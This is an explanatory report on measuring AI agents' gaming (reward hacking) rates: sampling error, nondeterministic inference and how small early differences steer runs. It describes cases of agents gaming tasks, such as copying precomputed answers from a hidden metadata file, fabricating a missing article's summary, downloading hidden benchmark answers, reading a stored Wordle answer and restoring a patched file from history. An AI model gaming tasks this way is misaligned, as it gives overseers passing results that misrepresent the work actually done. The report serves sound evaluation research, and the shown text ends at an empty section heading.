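# Run-to-Run Variation and Sample Size in Measuring How Often AI Agents Game Their Tasks

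## What is a gaming rate, and why does it vary from run to run?

An AI agent's gaming rate is the probability that it meets a task's literal measure of success in a way the task's designer did not intend. Researchers estimate it by running the agent many times and counting how often this happens. The same agent may take a shortcut on one attempt at a task and do the work honestly on the next, so the count varies when researchers repeat the test, and any published figure is partly due to chance.

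In this report, an agent is a large language model (a program that writes text one token, or word fragment, at a time) together with a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, memory and a loop in which to act. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and scaffold together. A rollout, or run, is one attempt by an agent at one task, from the first prompt to the final submission. A trajectory is the full record of a run, consisting of the model's text, its tool calls and the environment's responses.

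*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes a harmless case of gaming. The agent had to search a 50 MB service log and write out the identifiers of entries that matched a time window and certain error codes. An honest solution takes about eight tool calls to parse the log, filter it, remove duplicates, and write the file. In one rollout, OpenAI's o3 instead listed the contents of the task folder, found a metadata file that the task description did not mention, and copied the precomputed identifiers from it in two calls. The answer was correct. When Thaman removed the metadata folder, the same agent solved the task honestly.

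Papers also call this behaviour reward hacking, specification gaming, exploiting or cheating, with slightly different meanings. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) counts an action as gaming if the developers or users did not intend it and it scores highly on the evaluation function. An honest wrong answer is not gaming, because it does not score highly. In one of the paper's tasks, the agent must answer questions stored in separate files, one of which is empty, and it knows that the checking code tests only whether an answer is in roughly the right format. Claude Sonnet 3.7 gamed this task by making up a summary of the missing article. Reporting that the file was empty would not have counted as gaming. A rollout can also be both correct and gamed. Thaman scores the two separately, and the log-file rollout counts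 as both.

### The rate and the observed fraction

A gaming rate applies to a particular model, scaffold, settings and set of tasks, so a claim that a model "games 5% of the time" is incomplete without them. Changing any one of these may change the rate. Thaman measured 13 models in an ordinary test environment and then in one with protected files, stricter checks and randomised intermediate outputs, and the pooled gaming rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%. Model settings can matter too. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found more gaming at high than at low reasoning effort in all six models they compared, though the error bars overlapped for three of them. The evidence that scaffolds matter is weaker. Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) moved two models from their makers' scaffolds to a shared one in *BAITBENCH*, a set of machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts. GPT-5.4's rate rose from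 50.9% to 58.0% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 71.1% to 67.0%, but neither change was larger than chance could produce.

A study estimates the gaming rate from an observed fraction, the number of gaming rollouts divided by the total number of rollouts. The meaning of that fraction depends on which rollouts are counted. In *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026), a model acting as judge labelled 17 of 2,300 attempts (0.74%) as reward hacking, but all 2,300 had passed their task. The fraction therefore estimates how often a passing attempt was gamed, and leaves out attempts where the agent tried a shortcut and still failed.

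Some published "rates" are not fractions of rollouts. In one setting from the suite by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, the model plays a customer-service agent that must send each customer a link for rating the conversation. The suite measures how much more often the model omits the link for hostile customers than for friendly ones, and sets negative differences to zero. No single conversation can count as gaming on this measure. Setting negative differences to zero also biases the estimate upward. If a model omitted the link for 20% of both kinds of customer, comparing 50 conversations with each kind would still give a "rate" of about 3% on average (this reference's calculation, using a normal approximation).

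### The binomial model and its standard error

The simplest model of the count treats every rollout as a toss of the same biased coin. Let p be the true gaming rate and n the number of rollouts, and suppose that rollouts do not influence one another. The number of gaming rollouts, k, then follows the binomial distribution:

P(k) = n! / (k!(n − k)!) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

An agent with a true gaming rate of 5% will game an average of one rollout in every 20. In a single set of 20 rollouts, the chance of seeing no gaming is 0.95^20, or about 36%. The chance of exactly one gaming rollout is about 38%, of exactly two about 19%, and of three or more about 8% (own arithmetic). If two teams each run 20 rollouts of this agent under the same conditions, there is about a one-in-twenty chance that one will report a rate of 0% and the other 15% or more.

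The standard error puts a number on this scatter. It is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value that is due to having a finite sample, and for yes-or-no outcomes it is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Since p is unknown, analysts substitute the observed fraction. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) does the same for language models' test scores. For a rate of 5% and 20 rollouts, the standard error is 4.9 percentage points, about as large as the rate itself. With 400 rollouts, it is 1.1 points. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of rollouts, halving it takes four times as many.

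A confidence interval uses the standard error to give a range for the true value. The 95% in a 95% interval describes the procedure rather than any single range: over many repeated studies, 95% of the ranges it produced would contain the true value. The usual formula is the observed fraction plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. If 100 of 400 rollouts show gaming, the estimate is 25%, the standard error is 2.2 points, and the interval is about 21% to 29% (own arithmetic). The formula fails when the count is small. One gaming rollout in 20 gives a range from −5% to 15%, although a rate can't be negative. None in 20 gives a range of zero width, which wrongly implies that the agent is certain never to game. Exact intervals avoid both problems.

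The coin-toss model also depends on counting the right unit. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), agents played several text games in succession while remembering the earlier ones, and each model produced 20 such trajectories. Models often needed a few games to discover the exploit, and once a model had used it, it almost certainly used it again. Counting each game as a separate coin toss would therefore greatly overstate how much information the 20 trajectories provide. Whole rollouts from a fresh start are much closer to independent, although rollouts of the same task still resemble each other more than rollouts of different tasks do.

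### The layers of variation

*Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* (2026) lists sampling methods, hardware, randomness in the environment and the evaluation procedure among the reasons results vary, and criticizes evaluators for often treating language models as deterministic. For gaming rates, it helps to sort the causes into three layers: what happens within a rollout, which tasks the study includes, and errors by the detector (the rule, person or model that decides whether a rollout counts as gaming).

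Within a rollout, the model draws its tokens partly at random. The tools and services around it add more variation through slow responses, rate limits, retries and timeouts (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025, *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*). The best measurements of variation within rollouts concern success, not gaming. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 trajectories on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks. The score from a single pass through the tasks varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which pass they picked. Every pass used the same tasks, so task selection cannot explain the variation. It persisted even at temperature zero, the setting at which a model should always choose its most probable token. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports 52 runs of each pairing on a single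 coding task, which gives a detailed picture of variation within that task but not within others.

The choice of tasks is the second layer of variation, and it can have a very large effect on the gaming rate. Prasad and colleagues used three families of tasks. In the first, the same entities (users or devices, say) appear in both the training and the test data, so an agent can look up part of an answer instead of predicting it. Judges found gaming in 82.5% of these cases. In the second, the training data contains near-copies of test rows, and the rate was 72.5%. In the third, the labels are coin flips, so there is nothing to learn, and the rate was 16.3%. The benchmark's headline rate of 57.1% is the average of the three. If half of the tasks had come from the coin-flip family and a quarter from each of the others, the same agents would have had a headline rate of about 47% (own arithmetic).

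Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls variation between answers to a fixed question prediction noise and variation due to the choice of questions data noise. The variances of the two add up to the total. Applied to gaming, with one rollout on each randomly drawn task and p_i for the gaming rate of task i, the sum is

p(1 − p) = average of p_i(1 − p_i) + variance of the p_i

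Two agents can have the same total variance from different sources. Suppose one agent games every task 5% of the time, while another always games one task in twenty and never games the others. Both have a gaming rate of 5%, but the first agent's variance is all within tasks (prediction noise) and the second's is all between tasks (data noise). A study with one rollout per task cannot distinguish the two agents, but running each task several times would. More rollouts per task reduce prediction noise, while only more tasks reduce data noise. Wang notes that someone who cares only about one specific set of questions can ignore data noise, but anyone making a general claim about an agent's conduct cannot.

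Detection adds the third layer of variation. Some of this variation is random, since a language model acting as judge may give different verdicts on the same trajectory. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with images and tools, measured this effect on success scores by running the judge three times over fixed trajectories. The standard deviations were 0.95 and 0.79 percentage points for two models. Repeating the whole agent run three times gave 1.21 and 0.70. Three repetitions give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, but judging evidently contributed a non-negligible part of the noise. Judges can also differ consistently from one another. On the coin-flip tasks of Prasad and colleagues, one judge flagged gaming in 11.7% of rollouts and the other in 21.0%, although the two agreed 93.6% of the time across all tasks.

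Errors of this kind distort the measured rate most when gaming is rare. If the true rate is 1% and a detector catches every case of gaming but also flags 1% of honest rollouts, the observed rate will settle near 2%, and about half of the flagged rollouts will be honest (own arithmetic). Misses are harder to find. Thaman checked 50 flagged rollouts by hand and found three false alarms, all cases in which the agent had listed a directory without using what was there. A check of 50 unflagged rollouts found no missed gaming. That is reassuring, but if 2% of unflagged rollouts did contain gaming, a sample of 50 would still include none of them 36% of the time (own arithmetic), and 2% is more than three times the rate that Thaman reports for DeepSeek-V3.

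### Why it matters whether a rate is stable

Prasad and colleagues observe that the same agent sometimes gamed and sometimes did not on tasks of identical structure, and they speak of a "stochastic tendency". Their repetitions used newly generated versions of each task, so some of that variation may come from the data rather than the agent. Still, a gaming rate is meant to measure such a tendency, one that appears at about the same frequency in new runs. A rate that recurs in this way can be evidence about the agent, but if it disappears on repetition, it may have been due to chance.

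In preliminary work for the same paper, Prasad and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 train a smaller model to score well on a benchmark, with the explicit rules against cheating removed from the prompt. It cheated in two of three runs. With one added line that told it to log its experiments, it cheated in none of three. This was weak evidence that the line helped, because if it had no effect and two of the six runs were going to involve cheating anyway, both would fall in the group without the line one time in five by chance (own arithmetic). In the main study, agents that had to assess the validity of each experiment as they logged it gamed the task in 40 of 71 runs, and agents that only kept a log did so in 35 of 63, which is 56% in both groups. Prasad and colleagues conclude that the early effect did not reproduce. That is a little strong, because the main study used different tasks and both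 of its groups kept a log, so it tested a related instruction rather than the original one.

A gaming rate that is stable across fresh runs of the same tasks may still change on different tasks. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) argues that a disposition measured by personality-style tests describes a language model only to the extent that it reproduces when the items, framings or tasks change. Likewise, a gaming rate of 30% that recurs on one benchmark may be largely due to the shortcuts in that benchmark.

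Repeating runs does not show what causes the gaming, either. It averages out random error but not systematic error, so a detector that misclassifies a directory listing as gaming will keep doing so however many times the test is run. To learn about causes, someone has to change one thing and hold the rest fixed, as Thaman did by removing the metadata folder. The comparison between models in the same study is harder to interpret. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained by reinforcement learning (rewarding outputs that score well) directly from a base model, gamed in 13.9% of cases, against 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3, which shares that base. Sampling error cannot plausibly explain a gap that large. Yet Thaman treats the comparison as observational because the two models differ in all of their later training, not only in the reinforcement learning, and more runs would not remove those differences.

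## Why does the same prompt give different outputs, even at temperature zero?

For each position in the text, a language model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the software running the model uses those scores to pick one token. Above temperature zero the pick is partly random, so two runs from the same prompt soon differ. At temperature zero the software always picks the token with the highest score, but the output often still differs because the scores themselves change slightly from run to run.

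### From logits to tokens

The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. If token i has logit z_i and the temperature is T, its probability is

P(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where the sum runs over all tokens. A low temperature widens the gaps between the logits and so shifts probability towards the top token.

Suppose an agent is about to type a command and only two tokens are plausible: one with a logit of 2, which starts a command to search a log file, and one with a logit of 1, which starts a command to list the task folder and might reveal a shortcut. At T = 1, their probabilities are 73% and 27%. At T = 0.2, dividing the logits by T widens the gap between them from 1 to 5, and the probabilities become 99.3% and 0.7%. In 1,000 runs, the agent would list the folder about 269 times at the higher temperature and about seven times at the lower one (own arithmetic).

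At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so software instead picks the token with the highest logit, with no random draw. This is called greedy decoding. Many set-ups also use top-p, which restricts the draw to the most probable tokens, for example those that together make up 95% of the probability.

The random draws come from a formula that always produces the same sequence of numbers from a given starting value, called the seed. Even with the same seed, the logits can still differ between runs. In the example at T = 1, the software might choose the log search whenever the draw, a number between 0 and 1, is below 0.731. If a rounding difference lowers that threshold to 0.730, a draw of 0.7305 selects the folder listing instead. Greedy decoding uses no random draws, so the seed has no effect on which token is chosen.

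### How rounding changes the top token

Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a limited number of digits, and they round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Language models often run in BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps only seven binary digits after the leading one. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. If the two small numbers are added first, their sum is large enough to push the total up to the next value above 1 that BF16 can hold, about 1.0078 (own conversion to decimal). If the 1 comes earlier, each small number is lost to rounding and the total stays at 1. In FP32, a 32-bit format with 23 such digits, both orders give the same result.

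Each logit depends on a very large number of additions, which small programs called kernels carry out on a graphics processor (GPU). A server processes requests from many users together in batches. When a batch is large, a kernel can give each of the GPU's cores a complete sum to compute. When a batch is small, this would leave some cores idle, so the kernel splits each sum between several cores and then adds the partial results. This is faster, but it changes the order of addition. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, so the same prompt can get slightly different logits at different times of day.

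Usually this makes no difference, because the top token is well ahead, but a small change can swap two tokens that are nearly tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a model chose "know" (49.75%) over "have" (43.91%) under one configuration and "have" (46.65%) over "know" (46.64%) under another, so from that word on it was continuing a different text.

An older explanation is that outputs vary because of the timing of threads, the strands of work that a GPU runs in parallel. If a kernel adds partial results in the order in which the threads finish, the total depends on which thread is fastest. Yuan and colleagues give this explanation, which Horace He quotes and disputes in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). He accepts that adding results in this order would make them unpredictable, but points out that computing a language model's output normally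 involves no such additions. He multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got identical bits each time, but the result for the same row changed when he changed the batch size.

According to He, a server that received exactly the same set of requests would return the same outputs. The outputs look random to a user because the user can't see or control the other requests. This correction doesn't affect the measurements by Yuan and colleagues, because they deliberately varied batch size and hardware and did not rely on thread timing. If He is right, one remedy would be to write kernels that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size.

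### One thousand answers about Richard Feynman

Thinking Machines Lab asked the model Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. This produced 80 distinct completions, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 completions were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City".

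Under greedy decoding, the eight in 1,000 is how often the state of the server happened to put the "New York City" token ahead, not the model's probability of writing it. The same model might have given the same completion all 1,000 times under a steadier load, or more than 80 different ones under a more variable load.

The post's remedy is a set of batch-invariant kernels, which produce bit-identical results for a request whatever else the server is processing. Three of the model's operations need these kernels because they involve long sums: normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention (the step in which the model weighs earlier tokens). For matrix multiplication, the simplest solution is to use one kernel configuration for every batch size. Attention is harder, because long texts run slowly unless several cores share the sum. The usual method splits the sum into a number of parts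 that depends on the load. The batch-invariant kernel instead fixes the size of each part, so 1,000 stored positions always form three parts of 256 and one of 232.

With deterministic kernels, all 1,000 completions were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 short outputs took 26 seconds on the default software and 55 seconds with the first version of these kernels. A better attention kernel reduced this to 42 seconds, about 62% longer than the default.

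### Precision, hardware and expert routing

The type and number of GPUs can also change the arithmetic, as batch size does. Yuan and colleagues ran four models on five mathematics and coding benchmarks with greedy decoding, under 12 configurations that combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. The effect was largest for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that reasons at length before answering, on the 30 competition problems of AIME'24. The standard deviation of its accuracy across the configurations was 9.15 percentage points in BF16 and zero in FP32.

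The 9.15 points amount to fewer than three problems (own arithmetic) because the test is small. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was 1.04 points in BF16 and 0.12 in FP32. Rounding made the answers to more than 90% of the MATH500 problems diverge at some point in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32, but it changed the overall score very little. A gaming rate could also stay about the same from run to run even if different rollouts contain gaming each time.

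For a yes-or-no outcome, an independent rollout with gaming rate p has variance p(1 − p), whether the randomness comes from token sampling or from rounding. Rounding can raise the number of runs needed only if it changes p or makes the runs depend on one another. Yuan and colleagues also argue that rounding adds variance when the temperature is above zero, so researchers using BF16 may need substantially more runs, but this is doubtful for yes-or-no outcomes.

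Yuan and colleagues' figures show no clear extra variance. With 16 samples per AIME problem, the standard deviation of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's average score across six configurations was 1.7 points in BF16 and 1.2 in FP32. With 64 samples, BF16 had the lower standard deviation, at 0.4 points compared with 0.7 for FP32. If the within-problem variance averages 0.1, ordinary sampling error alone would give about 1.4 points with 16 samples and 0.7 with 64 (own arithmetic). Yuan and colleagues attribute the reversal to the small number of problems, which is reasonable, but that also makes the 16-sample result uncertain.

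Running everything in FP32 roughly doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. Yuan and colleagues offer a compromise called LayerCast, which stores the model's weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits just before each calculation. It uses 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of examples diverged. They advise anyone who reports a single greedy run to use FP32. Where computing resources allow, they prefer random sampling with several runs and error bars.

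Many large models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which a router scores many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token to a few of them. If two experts are nearly tied, a rounding difference can send the token to a different one, which changes the calculation by much more than a last digit. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the kernel for the expert layers may also change its settings with the number of tokens in the batch. These changes do not always matter. On one mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the paper reports that all 18 tuned settings gave bit-for-bit the same results as the setting used in a deterministic mode.

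Models with expert routing can still produce repeatable output. The model in the Feynman experiment uses experts, and with batch-invariant kernels it gave the same answer 1,000 times. Repeatability would be harder to achieve if each expert accepted only a limited number of tokens per batch, because one user's tokens could then displace another's. No summation order would prevent that. Xin and colleagues' guarantee excludes such models because it assumes that, mathematically, a request's output depends only on its own input.

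### Deterministic modes in open serving software

Most of this work runs models with vLLM or SGLang, two open-source programs that now have deterministic modes, which are off by default. vLLM's *Reproducibility* page says that, for the sake of speed, vLLM does not guarantee repeatable results by default. Even with the right settings, results repeat only on the same hardware and the same version of vLLM. An earlier edition of the documentation ruled out reproducibility for online serving.

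Support has widened since then. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* page still lists the mode as a beta feature, but it now works on NVIDIA, AMD and Intel processors, whereas it previously required recent NVIDIA processors. The tested models include large mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-oss-120b. SGLang's mode did not support mixture-of-experts models at launch, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), but SGLang's current documentation includes a configuration for one.

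In the launch tests, LMSYS ran 50 trials under varying batch conditions and found up to 18 distinct outputs in normal mode and only one in deterministic mode. The average slowdown with the two faster attention kernels was about 34%. Xin and colleagues measured much larger slowdowns with larger models spread over four GPUs, where the deterministic modes of the two programs took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per output token as the default settings. Their own system takes only 1.04 to 1.17 times as long because it keeps more of the fast kernels and fixes only the choices that depend on the batch. They also found that, without any such protection, changing the server load alone changed SGLang's answer on 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems, or 2.5%.

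On a shared server, producing deterministic output for one user also slows other users' requests. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that one request for deterministic output forces the whole batch through the slower kernels and cuts its throughput by 56%. *CoRun* (2026) reports that batch-invariant kernels reduce throughput by up to 74%. *LLM-42* suggests that such slowdowns may explain why people mostly use deterministic inference for debugging and verification.

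Even deterministic modes do not always give identical results. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines inference as deterministic if, for a fixed model and deployment, two requests with the same prompt and initial sampler state get bit-identical logits at every position both reach. This is stricter than batch invariance. At each step an agent sends back the conversation so far, and the server may reuse its stored calculations for the earlier part or repeat them, depending on how much memory is free. Reusing and repeating the calculations can group the additions differently.

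Qin and colleagues tested both programs under changes of this kind. With Llama 3.1-8B, vLLM's batch-invariant mode produced matching logits in every comparison. SGLang's deterministic mode did too with one attention kernel, but with another it matched in only 3 of 384 comparisons between text generated token by token and the same text processed all at once. With Gemma3-4B, both modes produced mismatches in every category of test. vLLM's list of tested models includes a Gemma 2 model but no Gemma 3, so its developers had not claimed that this case would work. Mismatched logits do not necessarily change any tokens, but a team that wants to replay agent runs exactly should first test the mode on its own model.

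### What hosted services let a user set

Researchers who reach a model through its maker's service cannot choose the kernels and often can no longer set the temperature. According to Anthropic's guide for Claude Sonnet 4.5, users in 2025 could set either temperature or top-p, but not both. Claude Opus 4.7 dropped both settings, according to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many model providers. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* reports the same change for Claude 5 Sonnet.

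According to the notes for LiteLLM, a software library for calling models from different providers, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra does not accept a temperature setting while its reasoning is on. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists five levels of reasoning effort, from low to max, and none of them turns reasoning off. Together, these imply that users cannot set the model's temperature at all.

API services differ in how they handle settings that a model does not support. OpenRouter ignores them, so a study could request temperature zero from Claude Opus 4.7, receive no error, and report a setting that never took effect. The same request can fail on Amazon's Bedrock service. In the forum thread *Opus 4.7 not functioning on Bedrock because of Temperature deprecation / 400*, the makers of the code editor Cursor confirmed that the model no longer accepts the temperature parameter and that their software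 was still sending it.

For models like these, outside researchers can measure the gaming rate only under the provider's own sampling settings. That may well be the rate they want, since other users get the same settings. But nobody outside the company can replay a particular rollout or check whether a different temperature would change the result.

### Temperature zero in agent runs

Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 agent trajectories on SWE-bench Verified, using a design that allows a direct comparison of temperatures. They paired each of three models with each of two scaffolds and ran every pair at its recommended temperature and at zero, going through all 500 tasks ten times at each setting. The models were Qwen3-32B, a general model; DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B with further training for agentic coding; and Devstral-2, a larger coding model. The researchers wrote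 one scaffold, the minimal nano-agent, themselves. The other, R2E-Gym, has more features and was used in training DeepSWE-preview. The researchers ran the first two models on their own processors with vLLM and accessed Devstral-2 through its maker's service, which still let users set the temperature.

The table gives the mean percentage of tasks solved, with the standard deviation across the ten runs in brackets.

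| Model | Scaffold | Recommended temperature | Solved at that temperature | Solved at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 0.6 | 16.4 (0.7) | 16.4 (1.2) |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 0.6 | 23.9 (1.4) | 22.3 (1.8) |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 1.0 | 31.4 (1.0) | 20.4 (1.0) |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 1.0 | 34.4 (1.5) | 19.2 (1.5) |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 0.2 | 63.5 (1.1) | 63.8 (1.6) |
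| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 0.2 | 34.9 (1.5) | 35.4 (1.7) |

Setting the temperature to zero made runs diverge later, but it did not reduce the spread between runs in any of the six pairs. The spread was larger at zero in four pairs, which is weak evidence of a real increase because a standard deviation from ten runs is uncertain by about a quarter of its value (own arithmetic). The study does not separate the causes of the remaining spread, which could include rounding in the model's calculations and changes in the tools and their timing.

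The effect of temperature zero on the average score depended on the model. DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks on nano-agent at its recommended temperature but only 20.4% at zero, and its score on R2E-Gym fell by 15.2 points. Both drops are more than 20 times their standard errors (own arithmetic). Devstral-2's score hardly changed, but its recommended temperature was already close to zero. Bjarnason and colleagues take the DeepSWE-preview result to mean that random exploration helps the model solve problems. That may be right, but the comparison shows only that temperature matters. Greedy decoding can also trap a model in repeated text, which would lower the score even if exploration didn't help.

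### Reproducible runs and estimated rates

The study measured solved tasks, not gaming, but the same problem arises for a gaming rate. An agent that solves a third fewer tasks at temperature zero is writing different code and may also take shortcuts more or less often. If people use the agent at temperature 1, even a precisely measured gaming rate at temperature zero may differ from the rate in actual use.

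In a fully deterministic set-up, repeating a run adds no information. Suppose an agent faces one choice on each of ten tasks, and at temperature 1 it takes the shortcut with probability 30% and works honestly otherwise, so its gaming rate is 30%. Greedy decoding always picks the more likely option, which here is honest work, so the observed rate is zero. A researcher who ran each task 100 times would see no gaming in 1,000 rollouts and might conclude from the binomial formula that the rate is very close to zero, but those rollouts contain only ten paths, each repeated 100 times. If the shortcut's probability were 55%, greedy decoding would give a gaming rate of 100%. Real agents make many choices in a run, so the greedy path may not match the most common outcome, and there is no reason to expect its gaming rate to match the average over sampled runs.

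Some repeated runs still differ at temperature zero, but how often they differ depends on the server's load and on how the tools happen to behave. The same agent could therefore show different rates of gaming on a busy afternoon and on a quiet night, and neither would be an estimate of its rate at the temperature in normal use.

Researchers can get both repeatable runs and a proper sample by keeping the normal temperature, turning on a deterministic mode, and giving each rollout its own recorded seed. SGLang's version generates random noise from the seed, adds it to the logits, and picks the token with the highest total. According to SGLang, responses then vary across seeds but are always the same for a given seed. If a rollout shows gaming, researchers can replay it from its seed and examine the step where the agent found the shortcut.

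Default seeds can make repeated samples identical. In its deterministic mode, SGLang uses a seed of 42 unless the user supplies another, so a researcher who sends the same prompt 100 times at temperature 1 could get 100 copies of one answer. vLLM sets its global seed to 0 by default, which is meant to keep results consistent between launches even above temperature zero. A team that restarts the server and repeats its study could therefore get its first sample again instead of a new one.

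A seed also applies only to the model's part of a rollout. If a command returns a new timestamp or a web search returns a different page, the next prompt changes and the replay can diverge from the original run. To repeat a whole agent run exactly, researchers must also restore the environment to its starting state and make the tools return the same replies.

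## How does a small early difference lead one run to gaming and another to honest work?

A language model chooses each token based on all the text before it, so once two runs differ by a single token, the model computes different probabilities for everything that follows. In an agent run, a different word in the model's reasoning can lead to a different command, which returns different output, and the scaffold adds that output to the model's context. One run's context may then include the name of an answer file that never appears in the other's.

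### How early runs diverge

Bjarnason and colleagues treated each trajectory, including the tools' replies, as one sequence of tokens and found the first position at which two runs of the same task differed. For DeepSWE-preview on the nano-agent scaffold, the median position was token 5 at the recommended temperature of 1.0 and token 56 at temperature zero. For Qwen3-32B on the same scaffold, it was token 9 at temperature 0.6 and token 32 at zero. These positions fall within the first 1% of the trajectory. Agents in the study averaged about 31 tool calls per run (own arithmetic), so nearly all of the work was still ahead when the runs diverged.

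In one of their examples, the task was to add a new method to the Paginator class of Django, a web framework. Two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature zero shared their first 93 tokens. Then one continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code". The first run began by searching a single file whose path the model had assumed, while the second began by searching the whole directory. The first run put the new method in the wrong place, which broke the file's syntax, and failed. The second found the right place and solved the task.

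Bjarnason and colleagues attribute the opposite outcomes to the difference at token 94, but two runs can't establish that. The first run had assumed the correct file and made its mistake later. Both runs also made many more choices after token 94, and further rounding differences could have changed any of them. If the agent solved this task half the time whichever sentence it wrote, two runs would still end in opposite outcomes half the time (own arithmetic). A proper test would continue the run many times from each version of token 94 and compare the success rates.

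### Finding a loophole and using it

To game a task, an agent usually has to find a loophole and then use it. Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026), in *BenchShield*, describe a task that asks the agent to group telecom records belonging to the same entity. One run built a program that worked from the supplied data. Another found the task's public repository, downloaded the hidden answers and converted them to the required format. Both runs received the same reward. An agent that never looks for the repository can't take the second route, whatever it would have done with the answers. The gaming rate is therefore a product:

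P(gaming) = P(find) × P(use, given find)

An early difference can change either factor. In the earlier example, an agent has a 27% chance of listing the task folder and a 73% chance of searching the log. Suppose it games the task in 30% of the runs where it lists the folder and in 1% of the runs where it searches the log. Its overall gaming rate is then about 8.8% (own arithmetic). One token has raised the chance of gaming from 1% to 30%, but most runs that list the folder still end in honest work.

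*Hack-Verifiable Environments* shows how much it can matter whether an agent finds a way to game its task. Agents played Wordle, a game of guessing a secret five-letter word, with the answer stored in a file that they could read. The researchers hid the file at six levels of difficulty and ran each model 30 times per level. At the easiest level the prompt gave the file's location, and at the next the agent had to list its home folder to see it. Qwen3.6-plus and Kimi K2.5 gamed every run at the easiest level and none at the five harder ones. Apparently, both models would read the answer if they knew where it was but did not look for it. The prompt at the easiest level may also have made reading the file seem allowed, so the difficulty of finding it may not explain the whole drop.

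Agents do not always use the loopholes they find. In one Wordle game, Gemini 3.1 Pro noticed that the software filled out short guesses with letters from the secret word. It decided that using this would break the rules and went back to guessing, although it also looked into where the secret word was stored.

Some gaming does not fit the two-stage picture as well. Prasad and colleagues examined what agents wrote in 681 runs that both of their judges had labelled as gaming. In 404 of these runs (59%), the agent identified the shortcut or questioned whether its method was valid. In the others, the agent may have noticed the shortcut without mentioning it, or used leaked information without recognising it as a leak.

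Gaming can be very brief. In three of the cases in *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, the agent was supposed to repair a security flaw but instead restored the repaired file from the project's version history, which takes a single command. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes 169 gaming trajectories with a median of 264 commands, of which a median of one was gaming. However, 128 of these trajectories are synthetic, and researchers inserted the gaming commands in them, so the median of one partly reflects their design.

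### A simple model with a constant chance per step

Suppose that an agent has the same chance h of starting to game at every step, whatever happened before. The chance that it stays honest for T steps is (1 − h)^T, so its gaming rate is

P = 1 − (1 − h)^T

If h is 0.1%, the rate is about 2% for a run of 20 steps, 9.5% for 100 steps and 23% for 264 steps (own arithmetic). When the rate is low, it is close to h × T, so doubling the length of the run nearly doubles the rate.

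A real agent's chance of gaming changes during the run. The formula remains exact if each step has its own chance:

P = 1 − (1 − h_1)(1 − h_2) … (1 − h_T)

Here h_t is the chance that gaming begins at step t in a run that has been honest until then. It may be close to zero until the agent sees the loophole, rise sharply at that point, and fall again if the honest solution starts to work.

The per-step chance h also differs between tasks, so extrapolating from short runs to long ones is risky. Suppose that half of the tasks have no loophole and that h is 0.2% in the other half. The average rate of gaming is then 2.0% at 20 steps and 9.1% at 100, almost the same as with a uniform h of 0.1%. But at 1,000 steps it is 43% instead of 63%, and it cannot exceed 50% however long the runs are (own arithmetic).

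Agents can work for a long time without gaming if the loopholes are closed. In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents 12 hours per task to improve published scientific models. The agents could not access the test data, and a separate agent computed the scores. Auditing agents flagged none of these runs for gaming. In a pilot study that used the original research code without these protections, the researchers found severe gaming in 5 of 12 tasks.

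The timing of gaming within a run is another check on the model. Zheng and colleagues had people label 456 trajectories, 314 of which contained gaming. The median first attempt came 60% of the way through the run and the median first success 76% of the way through, although agents began looking around early. If h were small and constant, the median first attempt would come just before the halfway point (own arithmetic).

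This is expected if h rises as agents explore or run into difficulty, but there are other possible reasons. An agent that succeeds by gaming may stop soon afterwards, which shortens the run and puts the attempt near its end. Also, 80 of the trajectories contained more than one separate exploit, and the later ones would raise the median.

### Gaming in repeated games

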